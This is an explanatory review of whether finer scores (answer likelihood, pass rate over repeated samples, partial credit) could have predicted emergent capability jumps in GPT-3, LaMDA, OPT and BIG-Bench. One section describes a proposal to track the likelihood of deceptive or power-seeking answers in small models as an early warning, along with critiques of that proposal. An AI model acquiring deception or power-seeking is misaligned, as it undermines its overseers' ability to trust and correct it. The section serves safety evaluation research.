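# Retrospective tests of whether continuous proxies foresaw later capability jumps in language models

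## What a continuous proxy is and what a retrospective test must show

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until it predicts an enormous body of text well. Larger models with more training predict text better, and the improvement is regular enough for developers to plan around. But some abilities, such as adding two numbers, can stay near zero across many sizes of model and then climb steeply. A developer who checks only whether whole answers are right sees almost no improvement until the climb has begun. Several research groups have gone back to smaller or older models, measured them with finer scores, and asked whether those scores could have predicted the climb.

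### Compute, model families and threshold abilities

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) estimated it for OpenAI's GPT-3 at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. With about 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that makes $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. GPT-3 was the largest of a model family, a set of models of different sizes that share one training recipe. The family had eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. All eight had the same basic design and were trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rises in proportion to size. A scaling curve plots a score on the vertical axis against compute on the horizontal axis, where each equal step usually multiplies compute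 by ten.

For general text prediction, the curve is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Brown and colleagues extended that line 100 times further than earlier work and saw at most a slight departure from it. Accuracy on arithmetic rose much more abruptly. The same team gave every model 2,000 random three-digit additions, with fifty worked examples in the prompt, and counted only exactly correct answers. Models below 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full GPT-3, which used 13.6 times as much compute, got 80%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) sets this curve beside the smooth one and compares the two to weather and seasons. Any one task is a small part of what a model does, so performance on it is harder to predict than overall performance, just as a single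 day's weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

A threshold ability is one on which smaller models score near zero (or near chance, where guessing earns points) and larger models score clearly higher. Most researchers call this an "emergent ability", after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). That paper places the threshold for three-digit addition at the 13-billion-parameter model. The threshold depends on how a model is built and trained as well as on the ability. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, even though GPT-3 was trained with more compute.

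Researchers can also misexplain flat scores, because the scores alone don't show whether a model is the wrong kind or just too small. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Brown and colleagues thought its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Wei and colleagues later pointed out that PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a change of architecture, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

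### Three finer scores

Target scores are the ones users care about, such as exact match, multiple-choice accuracy and the number of whole tasks completed. A continuous proxy is a finer score on the same task that can change while the target score stays flat. The main proxies are the likelihood the model assigns to the correct answer, the pass rate over repeated samples, and partial credit.

Answer likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the reference answer. For an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

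$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Researchers usually report the logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct answer, or the cross-entropy loss, $-\frac{1}{n}\ln P(a \mid x)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss falls as the answer becomes more probable. Suppose two models are asked "What is 48 plus 76?" and the answer, 124, is a single token. The smaller model gives it a probability of 0.001 and the larger one 0.02, but both give some other number a higher probability. If each model outputs its most probable answer, both score zero on exact match, although the loss is 6.9 for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger one. On multiple-choice tests, the target score is usually already computed from likelihoods. Brown and colleagues, for example, compared the likelihood of each option and took the highest.

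An early use of the idea is in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which reports that the loss on the correct answer to arithmetic questions improves smoothly with size across the GPT-3 family. The paper also tests models on who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Tiny models put no significant probability on the correct names. Larger ones put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions, and only still larger models got both right. A rising likelihood may therefore reflect a model learning what kind of answer fits the question, which can happen well before it learns the answer itself.

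Resampled pass rate is the share of many sampled attempts that succeed. A model can draw its answer at random according to its own probabilities instead of printing the top choice, and so can make many different attempts at one question. With $s$ successes in $N$ attempts, the estimate is $\hat{p} = s/N$. If 3 of 1,000 sampled programs pass the tests for a coding problem, the resampled pass rate is 0.3%. Where only one string counts as correct, this estimates the answer likelihood by counting. It is more useful where many different answers would do, as in programming, because the probability of one particular reference program is then a poor guide to the chance of writing any working program. A related quantity is pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds:

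$$\text{pass-at-}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

At a pass rate of 0.3%, pass-at-100 is about 26%.

Partial credit rewards the correct parts of an answer or the correct steps of a task. If there are $m$ parts, and $c_j$ is 1 when part $j$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j$. A model that answers 134 to the sum above gets two of the three digits right, so it scores 0.67 with partial credit and 0 with exact match.

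Much of the steepness arises because a whole task succeeds only if every step does. If a task takes $m$ independent steps and each succeeds with probability $q$, the whole task succeeds with probability $q^m$. For ten steps, a step success rate of 50% gives 0.1% on the whole task, 80% gives 11% and 95% gives 60%. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes the same point with coins: as the chance of heads on one coin rises steadily, the chance that all $k$ coins land heads rises sharply. This arithmetic underlies the argument that threshold abilities are a "mirage" of harsh scoring. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) treats the dispute over that argument as the central one in the field. Even if every jump is an effect of the scoring, a developer still needs to forecast how much compute it takes before a model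 starts to succeed at the whole task.

### What a test of 100 questions can miss

A score of zero can mean that a model never succeeds, or that the test is too short to detect its rare successes. Suppose the true pass rate is 0.1% on every question of a 100-question test, about the rate for the ten-step task above when each step works half the time. With one attempt per question, the model scores 0% with probability $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$.

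If the model attempts each question 100 times, that makes 10,000 attempts with about ten expected passes, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 1 in 22,000. The count still varies by chance, but it falls between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, giving a measured rate of 0.04% to 0.16%. For rare successes, the relative standard error is about one over the square root of the number of passes, here about a third. That is precise enough to tell 0.1% from 0.01%, which one attempt per question cannot do. Even if the pass rate rose a thousandfold, from 0.0003% to 0.3%, the single-attempt test would most likely show zero passes both before and after.

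Extra attempts sharpen the measurement only on the questions in the test. The example assumed that every question has the same 0.1% chance of being solved. If instead the model always solves one question in a thousand and never solves the others, a sample of 100 questions contains no solvable one about 90% of the time, and even 10,000 attempts at that sample produce no correct answers. Testing more questions would help in that case. Resampling also does little for multiple-choice tests with four options, because blind guessing is already right a quarter of the time. Answer likelihood is the natural proxy for those tests.

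### Re-scoring, back-tests and registered forecasts

Studies that look back at old models differ in how strictly they test whether a proxy predicts later results. Re-scoring means measuring old models again with a finer score, without forecasting anything. In a back-test, the analyst fits a curve to smaller models only and compares its forecast with a larger model's known result. In a registered forecast, the forecaster commits to a prediction before the larger model's result is known.

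Re-scoring is the weakest of these, even when it produces a smooth curve. Someone who already knows where addition took off can try the likelihood of the answer, the number of correct digits and various measures of distance from the right number, then keep whichever gives the smoothest line. A forecaster working before the jump does not know which score matters. A smooth proxy also does not show how to convert its values into the target score. If the loss on an answer falls steadily from 7 to 4, the forecaster still needs to know the loss at which the model starts getting answers right, which can be observed only once some model has done so. Wei and colleagues found that cross-entropy improved while target scores stayed flat, but they found no straightforward way to predict the jump from it.

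Partial credit can also depend on hindsight because, as Windows on Theory argues, we may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable components before we have solved it. A list of steps written beforehand may omit one, and if no small model can do that step, small models will score zero on the whole task however well they do the others.

A back-test removes part of this advantage of hindsight, because the curve has to predict a point it was not fitted to. But the analyst still knows the answer while choosing the shape of the curve, the tasks and the models to include, and may unintentionally settle on choices that work. Only a registered forecast removes this problem, but such forecasts are few, and one good result could be luck.

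### Lead, error and misses

A forecast's lead, or how far ahead it reaches, is the target model's training compute divided by that of the largest model in the fit. A forecast of GPT-3 fitted to smaller models in its family has a lead of 13.6 if the largest has 13 billion parameters, and 26 if the largest has 6.7 billion. The ratio is cleanest within one family, for the reason PaLM illustrates. Converting it to months depends on how fast developers scale up.

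There are at least three common ways to measure forecast error. With forecast $f$ and actual result $a$, the error in percentage points is $|f - a|$, the relative error is $|f - a|/a$, and the error on a log scale is $|\log_{10}(f/a)|$, which counts orders of magnitude. GPT-3's two-digit addition is a real example. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 8.9% and the 6.7-billion one 11.9%. A straight line through those two points, with both axes logarithmic, predicts about 14.6% for the 13-billion-parameter model. That model scored 55.5%, with only 1.9 times as many parameters as the 6.7-billion one. The table compares this forecast with two invented ones.

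| Forecast | Result | Percentage points | Relative error | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (invented) | 1% | 0.9 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 14.6% (two-digit addition) | 55.5% | 40.9 | 74% | 0.58 |
| 70% (invented) | 80% | 10 | 12.5% | 0.06 |

The forecast of 0.1%, against a true rate of 1%, has the smallest error of the three in percentage points and the largest on a log scale. Which measure is right depends on how the model will be used. For someone who will try once, 0.1% and 1% are both useless, so the forecast was fine. For someone who can try a hundred times and check the results, the forecast implied a 9.5% chance of at least one success when the true chance was 63%, an error of 54 points on pass-at-100. Relative error also penalizes overestimates more, since a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is ten times too high is off by 900%. A log scale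 treats both directions equally.

Misses are tasks where the proxy gave no usable warning because it stayed flat until the target score moved, went the wrong way, or pointed to a rise that never came. The last kind is a false alarm, and the GPT-3 models offer a possible example. When tested on 10,000 words spelled backwards, the smallest model restored 0% of them and the 13-billion-parameter model restored 0.42%, a slow rise that might have suggested a developing ability. The full GPT-3, trained with 13.6 times the compute of the 13-billion model, reached only 0.44%. Models below 6 billion parameters had scored under 1% on both this task and three-digit addition, but only addition improved sharply at larger sizes. A study can find false alarms only if it includes tasks that did not jump, so one that starts from a list of known threshold abilities will miss them all.

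## Six BIG-Bench tasks re-scored by cross-entropy

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues re-scored models on six BIG-Bench tasks they had already classed as threshold abilities, using cross-entropy loss, the measure developers use to track how well models predict text in general. All the models date from 2022 or earlier.

### The models and the flat region

The models belong to LaMDA, a family that Google described in 2022. Wei and colleagues list 13 sizes, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, with training compute rising about 168,000-fold, from $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ to $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Unlike the GPT-3 models, they were trained on different amounts of text. The 29-billion-parameter model trained on 132 billion tokens and the 69-billion one on 292 billion, so size and data both more than doubled and compute rose 5.2 times. Arithmetic scores jump at the 69-billion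 model, and either the added parameters or the added data could have contributed.

In three of the tasks, the model writes out an answer. These tasks are arithmetic (three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication), converting text in the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, and unscrambling words. The prompt contains two worked examples. The target score is exact match for arithmetic and unscrambling. The phonetic task uses BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference text. The other three are classification tasks, with accuracy as the target score. One of them, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so the standard error at 50% accuracy is about 9 percentage points. Wei and colleagues warn that its curve may be noisy.

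Every target score stayed close to random up to about $10^{22}$ FLOP. Wei and colleagues equate that limit with 27 billion parameters, but their list of models gives $6.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for the 8.6-billion-parameter LaMDA and $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ for the 29-billion-parameter one. The 69-billion-parameter model used $1.2 \times 10^{23}$. Forecasting the arithmetic jump from the last flat model's results would have meant extrapolating about 5-fold in training compute if the 29-billion-parameter model counts as flat, and about 18-fold if it does not.

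### Improvement that the target scores missed

Wei and colleagues described two possible outcomes beforehand. If the loss stayed flat wherever the target score was flat, the models in that range were not improving at the task. If the loss improved while the target score stayed at chance, the models were improving in a way that exact match, BLEU and accuracy did not capture, until at some critical scale the improvement raised the target score too.

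On all six tasks, the loss was already improving below the threshold. This agreed with an earlier finding by BIG-Bench's creators. Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, wrote in his 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the BIG-Bench paper showed the log-probability of the correct answers improving smoothly with scale. The BIG-Bench plots covered seven tasks whose usual scores turned sharply upwards, with each log-probability divided by the number of characters in the answer.

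*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author was one of BIG-Bench's 450 contributors, reports that tasks relying on knowledge or memorization improved gradually and predictably, while breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or components, or with brittle metrics, which one small slip can reduce to zero. This fits the fact that the chance of completing a multi-step task is the product of the chances of completing each step. It only loosely fits the results of Wei and colleagues, who sorted BIG-Bench's 210 tasks by hand and found no clear trend in which kinds jump. Tasks tagged as analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation or truthfulness had some of the highest shares of threshold abilities, while arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low ones. A large share of the tasks tagged "multi-step" stayed flat even for the largest models.

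The two outcomes also don't cover the possibility that a model's loss on an answer falls because the model has improved at something other than the task.

### Right and wrong options improved together

On the three classification tasks, Wei and colleagues separated the log-probability of the correct option from that of the incorrect ones. The loss fell on both. This sounds impossible, because they had normalized the probabilities so that the options for each question sum to one. They explain that larger models give fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1, so fewer extremely small values drag the averages down. (They also write that both log-probabilities "decrease", but loss is the negative of log-probability, and their explanation fits only a rise.)

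A small example shows how far this effect can go. Take a test with two options per question and a model that knows nothing about the subject but is very sure of itself. It gives 0.99 to one option and 0.01 to the other, and the option it prefers is right half the time. The average log-probability of the right option is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01) \approx -2.31$$

and the wrong option has the same average. A larger model that knows just as little, but gives both options 0.5, averages $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ on each. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 70% while accuracy is 50% for both models. With $k$ options, a model can bring its loss down to $\ln k$ by hedging alone. Only a loss below that level requires some knowledge of the answers, or at least of how often each option is correct.

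The two averages eventually separated on all three tasks, at a little over $10^{22}$ FLOP. Accuracy rose over the same range, as expected, because the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. The gap in likelihood between right and wrong options would have been a better proxy than the likelihood of the right option alone, but on these tasks it appeared too late to give much warning of the rise in accuracy.

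Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found the same pattern on far more tasks. They studied six of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so compute varied about 1,400-fold. On 74 BIG-Bench multiple-choice tasks, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) fell with size for right and wrong options alike. They had expected larger models to assign lower probability to the wrong options, because most of those are false. They then replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in ordinary text with random ones, and larger models had lower perplexity even on entirely random text. They attribute this to larger models being better at adapting to whatever the context contains, including noise.

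A rising answer likelihood therefore reflects both progress on the task and general improvement at continuing text. Xia and colleagues find a more useful signal across tasks, where the gap between the likelihoods of right and wrong options widens gradually over training and accuracy improves with it. They also report that a model's perplexity on general text strongly predicts its performance across the 74 tasks, regardless of model size. But an aggregate trend can be gradual even if individual tasks jump at different points, so a forecaster worried about one ability needs the curve for that ability.

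### The loss bent where the target scores jumped

On the three tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues saw an "elbow" in the loss, where slow improvement became much faster, at the same scale as the jump in the target score. Wei later found that the loss for arithmetic is slightly smoother than the exact-match score, while the loss for phonetic transliteration has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend and would be hard to predict.

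An elbow matters because a forecaster can only extend the part of the curve that comes before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss per token on two-token answers is 3.7 for the last model before the elbow and has been falling by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in compute. The trend then predicts a loss of 3.4 at ten times the compute, or a typical answer probability of $e^{-6.8}$, about 0.1%. If the loss instead falls to 1.5, the typical probability is $e^{-3}$, about 5%. The forecaster would have predicted some improvement but underestimated the probability by a factor of about 45.

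Partial-credit scores did no better. Wei and colleagues scored three generative threshold abilities with every measure BIG-Bench provided for them. Besides BLEU, these included ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference's wording an answer covers, and BLEURT, a trained model that grades how close an answer is to the reference. All of these reward inexact answers, and on all three tasks every score rose sharply at the same threshold as the target score. They left out word unscrambling because credit for matching words makes little sense when the answer is a single word.

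That test is limited because BLEU and ROUGE compare words, so they can miss an answer that has two of three digits right. Finer scores such as token edit distance do make improvement on addition and multiplication look smooth. But Wei and colleagues argue that, however partial credit is given, harsh scoring of written answers cannot explain jumps on classification tasks, where no answer is partly right. Nor does it explain why the intermediate steps of a multi-step problem suddenly become better than random.

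### Tasks where the loss fell and accuracy did not rise

Performance jumped on all six tasks, so they cannot show whether cross-entropy loss also falls on tasks where no jump follows. Wei and colleagues could have checked this on the more than 40 BIG-Bench tasks they list on which no model they examined beat chance, not even the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, but they report no loss curves for those tasks. If the loss fell on those tasks too, a falling loss would not distinguish abilities that will emerge from ones that will not.

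Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, offers a rough comparison of this kind. Marín ran 250 questions each from three tests on OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, a range of 240 in size and roughly the same in compute, and on Pythia, a family from the research group EleutherAI, at five sizes up to 6.9 billion. One test came from the mathematics subjects of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The others were arithmetic and a test of whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The OPT results were:

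| Test | Change in loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU mathematics | −31% | flat, 19–20% (chance is 25%) |
| Arithmetic | −27% | rose from 2.4% to 31% |
| Quora question pairs | −16% | flat, around 60% |

The loss fell furthest on MMLU mathematics, where accuracy did not move. It went from 3.1 to 2.1, which corresponds to the typical probability on the correct answer rising from 4.5% to 12%. If that answer is one of four letters, as is usual on this test, a model that spread its probability evenly over the letters would give it 25%. The smaller models may just have been learning to reply with a letter, much as tiny models in the GPT-3 family learned to name a president before they learned to name the right one. Marín instead concludes that models learn to give wrong answers with more confidence.

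This is weak evidence. With 250 questions the standard error is about 2.5 points, so scores of 19–20% are only about two standard errors below guessing. In another experiment in the same paper, Marín gives the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model 50% on MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with a flat 20%. The experiments also date from January 2024 and used models that were already old. Accuracy may also have risen only with more training compute. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for MMLU as a whole at $3$ to $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for the families they examined. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, OPT's 30-billion-parameter model took about $5 \times 10^{22}$. In that case, the loss would have fallen over a 240-fold range of compute that ended at least a factor of six below the threshold, without indicating when accuracy would rise.

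### Could the loss warn of dangerous abilities?

BIG-Bench's smooth plots also encouraged some AI safety researchers, who had worried that a model might abruptly acquire the capacity for deception or power-seeking, leaving developers no time to prepare. In 2022 they argued that evaluators could measure the log-likelihood of such behavior in models too small to carry it out. Evaluators would write questions on which one answer displays the behavior, then track the probability of that answer across model sizes. If it rose, developers could expect a problem and start testing countermeasures on small models. The proponents soon narrowed the claim, saying that the direction of the trend would be evidence about whether a behavior would eventually appear but could not be used to predict the scale at which it would.

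The general improvement that Xia and colleagues measured is a problem even for the narrower claim. If the likelihood of a coherent, deceptive reply rises with scale, the likelihood of coherent replies of every sort is probably rising too. A critic of the proposal suggested that evaluators look at the difference between the two, which removes much of the effect of general improvement. But on the three classification tasks, the equivalent difference, between right and wrong options, appeared only as accuracy rose.

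Another critic argued by analogy that the measured likelihood of a chimpanzee coming up with algebra would be close to zero, although humans, a closely related species, do algebra. A measurement taken just before the jump would have given no hint of it. The analogy is partly unfair because a chimpanzee is a single data point and has read no algebra, whereas the proposal relies on a series of models trained on much the same text, each of which gives every possible answer some probability. A tiny probability that doubles with each step in size is still informative. The objection has more force against abilities whose loss trend changes as models grow. On phonetic transliteration, an evaluator would have seen the loss improving but badly mispredicted the next few models. Answer likelihood also requires someone to write the answer down first, which evaluators cannot do for an ability nobody has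 thought of.

A model's score curve also depends on the prompt. In the BIG-Bench task Web of Lies, the model reads a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth, then says whether the last person is truthful. Wei and colleagues listed it among the tasks where no model beat chance. With the benchmark's usual prompt, which shows only questions and answers, PaLM stayed at 50% at every size. When the prompt's examples included written-out reasoning, accuracy climbed steadily from about 45% in the smallest model to about 100% in the largest, with no additional training.

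Measuring the likelihood of the answer straight after the question would have tested PaLM's ability to answer without working, so a flat proxy under one prompt is poor evidence that an ability is absent. Trying the better prompt on small models would not have been a reliable fix, because chain-of-thought prompts, as these are called, can also help only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues report that they helped LaMDA on math word problems only from about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and Wei adds that small models do worse with them than when answering directly. The proponents suggested multiple-choice questions and hundreds of differently worded tests for each behavior. That would reduce the dependence on any one phrasing, but it would not help if every test asked for an immediate answer.

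Proponents and critics also disagreed about what a smooth loss reveals about the model itself. Proponents thought the most natural reading was that one gradual change inside the model drives both the loss and the accuracy. Critics pointed to induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern it has already seen in its context. These form quite abruptly during training but cause only a small bump in the overall loss curve. A smooth curve can therefore hide a sudden internal change, particularly if it averages over many kinds of text. The proponents' best answer was that BIG-Bench measured likelihoods and accuracies on the same questions, so a sudden change that mattered for one would probably show in the other. The elbows in LaMDA's loss fit both views, because they could come from a sudden internal change or from a gradual one that speeds up.

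One participant in the debate said a blinded back-test would be fairly easy to run and expected it to work. An analyst who had not seen the large models' scores would try to predict where the target score would rise, using the small models' losses, the variation between questions and the definition of success.

### Wei's challenge

In a 2023 post, Wei turned that idea into a specific procedure, in which a forecaster would use the accuracy and cross-entropy loss of several small models to predict a large model's loss, then convert that loss into an exact-match score. Wei considered it an open question whether this would work and had seen no substantial evidence that smooth proxies could predict exact-match or multiple-choice performance.

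Wei thought partial credit for arithmetic was unhelpful and arbitrary, because someone who asks a chatbot for 15 plus 23 wants 38, even though 37 is closer than −2.591. He agreed that a smooth proxy would be very significant if it predicted the score people care about. He said forecasters can predict the loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, but can't predict other behaviors even from models with half the compute. One example of the unpredictable kind is GPT-3's score on BIG-Bench arithmetic, which spiked between the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models.

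Researchers have since attempted forecasts in these two steps, either of which can fail. The loss prediction fails if the loss curve has an elbow between the small models and the large one. The conversion can fail even if the predicted loss is exactly right, because the loss is an average over questions and doesn't show how the probabilities are spread across them. If answers are one token long and the model samples them from its own probabilities, its expected exact-match score is the average of $P(a \mid x)$ over the questions, while its loss is the average of $-\ln P(a \mid x)$. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1% on every question has a loss of 4.6 and an expected score of 1%. A model that gives it 90% on half the questions and about 0.01% on the rest has the same loss but an expected score of 45%.

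## GPT-3 arithmetic re-scored with partial credit

Wei was partly answering the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that converting a smooth score into a target score creates the jump. They proposed that a model's error rate on each token falls steadily as models grow, and that harsh scoring makes this steady progress look sudden. They tested this mainly on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and on BIG-Bench results, so their evidence on language models dates from 2022 or earlier.

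### How a steady error rate can look like a jump

Suppose the loss per token in a model family follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The probability of the right token is then $p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$. If an answer has $L$ independent tokens, the model matches it exactly with probability $p^L$. For partial credit, Schaeffer and colleagues chose token edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the model's answer into the reference answer. If the model gets the length right, the expected distance is about $L(1-p)$, which is proportional to the per-token error rate.

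With invented constants ($\alpha = -0.5$ and $c$ equal to one billion), the four model sizes they tested would do as follows on a five-token answer:

| Parameters | Loss per token | Probability of the right token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.69 | 18% | 0.02% | 4.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.88 | 42% | 1.2% | 2.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.39 | 68% | 14% | 1.6 |
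| 175 billion | 0.08 | 93% | 69% | 0.4 |

Exact-match accuracy is close to zero for the two smaller models and then rises to 69%, while the number of wrong tokens falls by a similar amount at every step.

Multiple-choice answers don't require a chain of correct tokens, but their grading has a cutoff. Windows on Theory compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-meter hurdle, whose jump height rises gradually while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. On a two-option question, a model that assigns 49% probability to the right option scores 0, and one that assigns 51% scores 1. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced this 0-or-1 grade with the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability assigned to the right one. Between these two models, it falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

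They assumed the power law for illustration and wrote that their argument does not depend on it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes loss and token probability as following a "smooth, predictable power law", though the study did not measure one. The losses that Wei and colleagues measured on LaMDA had elbows on three of six tasks, which a single power law does not produce.

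### Four models and two kinds of arithmetic

In March 2023, OpenAI's public interface offered four sizes of model from the GPT-3 family, which included InstructGPT, a version trained further to follow instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues had these models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. They scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance. As model size increased, exact-match performance rose sharply for answers of four or five digits, while token edit distance improved smoothly. As answers grew longer, exact match fell geometrically and edit distance rose almost in proportion to length, roughly as the formulas for the two metrics imply.

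Four points give little information about the shape of a curve. The two largest models differ by a factor of 26 in both parameters and training compute, and the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit addition, falls inside that gap.

Token edit distance is also a crude measure of arithmetic. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 plus 278, for which 376 is a better answer than −9.34. But if each digit is a token, 379 and 978 are equally far from 378, and if the whole number is one token, 376 earns no credit. A small model that starts replying with a few random digits instead of a sentence also reduces its edit distance without learning to add. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no model of how often language models write too many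 or too few tokens.

The second test kept exact match but used more questions, and every model scored above chance on both tasks, including models that had appeared unable to do them. Chance is a very low bar here, because a blind guess at the sum of two four-digit numbers is right about once in 9,000 tries at best. The smallest model in the invented table, at 0.02%, would beat chance but still get almost every sum wrong. Measuring its accuracy would take about 47,000 questions for ten expected correct answers. Researchers can generate that many sums by computer, but they can't do the same for questions that experts have to write.

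OpenAI's 2020 results had already hinted at this, since multiplication accuracy was never completely flat across model sizes. On 2,000 two-digit multiplications, with fifty worked examples in the prompt, the 125-million-parameter model got 1.35% right, the 13-billion one 7% and the 175-billion one 29%.

Three-digit addition is a harder case for the theory. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube root of GPT-3's exact-match score gives the implied accuracy per digit. That accuracy is under 22% below 6 billion parameters, 43% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. This curve is much gentler than the original, but the implied accuracy still more than quadruples between the 2.7-billion-parameter model and the largest one, which used 65 times the compute. Multiplying the digit probabilities explains part of the jump, and the rest would have to come from a steep improvement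 on single digits.

### Smooth curves but no forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues repeatedly call the re-scored results "predictable", but the predictions they confirmed were about how a curve changes with the metric, the number of questions or the length of the answer. They did not fit a curve to the small models alone and use it to forecast a larger one, or estimate the model size at which any task would cross a threshold. Their study is therefore a re-scoring, with no lead time or forecast error to report.

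A back-test with the same models would have fitted a power law to the three smaller ones and predicted the edit distance of the 175-billion-parameter model, which is 26 times the size of the largest of the three. Since the power law has two constants, three points would have left only one degree of freedom for checking the fit. Converting the predicted distance into an exact-match score would have been harder.

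Schaeffer and colleagues made their claims more modest between versions. The preprint says that the researcher's choice of metric creates emergent abilities. The conference version says that this choice can explain them, and that nothing in the paper rules out genuine ones. It advises forecasters that continuous or linear metrics are "probably better", and that anyone who prefers a harsh metric may need a lot of test data.

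### A three-point error in the proxy

Even if the theory is right, small errors in the per-token score can become large errors in the target score. Suppose a forecaster expects a model to get 90% of tokens right, and the true figure is 93%. With independent errors:

| Answer length | Forecast, at 0.90 per token | Result, at 0.93 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 59% | 70% |
| 50 tokens | 0.5% | 2.7% |

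The forecast is 11 percentage points too low for the short answer and about two points too low for the long one. But the true rate for the long answer is five times the forecast, an error of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The forecast implies a 40% chance that at least one of 100 attempts at the long answer is correct (pass-at-100), but the actual figure is 93%.

The three-point error in per-token accuracy also changes the predicted scale at which a model gets half of all 50-token answers right, which requires 98.6% accuracy per token. If the loss follows the power law with $\alpha = -0.5$, a model at 90% needs about 58 times more parameters to get there, and a model at 93% needs about 27 times more. With $\alpha = -0.25$, where the loss falls more slowly, the figures are about 3,300 and 750. The error therefore shifts the forecast by a factor of two in the first case and more than four in the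 second, before counting any error in $\alpha$.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that exact match on longer answers stays low until accuracy on each part is nearly perfect. For a 50-token answer, exact match rises from 1% to 50% as per-token accuracy goes from 91% to 98.6%, whereas for a five-token answer the same rise is spread between 40% and 87%. Forecasting exact match on long answers therefore requires a proxy accurate to a fraction of a percentage point.

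All of this assumes independent errors, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is false in practice. An average per-token accuracy of 90%, like an average loss, can come from very different distributions of errors. A model that gets nine answers in ten entirely right and the tenth entirely wrong scores 90% on exact match at any answer length, whereas independent errors would give about 0.5% on 50-token answers.

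### Which BIG-Bench metrics jump

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models with reported threshold abilities, so they turned to published BIG-Bench results. If jumps come from metrics, they reasoned, jumps should appear under a few metrics and be absent under the rest. They looked for them with a measure devised by the benchmark's creators, applied to scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$ ordered by model size:

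$$\text{emergence score} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

This metric divides the total range by the size of a typical step. The result is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst. Scores of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 50 give 49, while a climb from 10 to 50 in steps of 10 gives 4.

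Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible jumps by this measure. Wei's hand-made list of threshold abilities gave a similar count of 4 out of 39. Multiple-choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of the abilities on that list.

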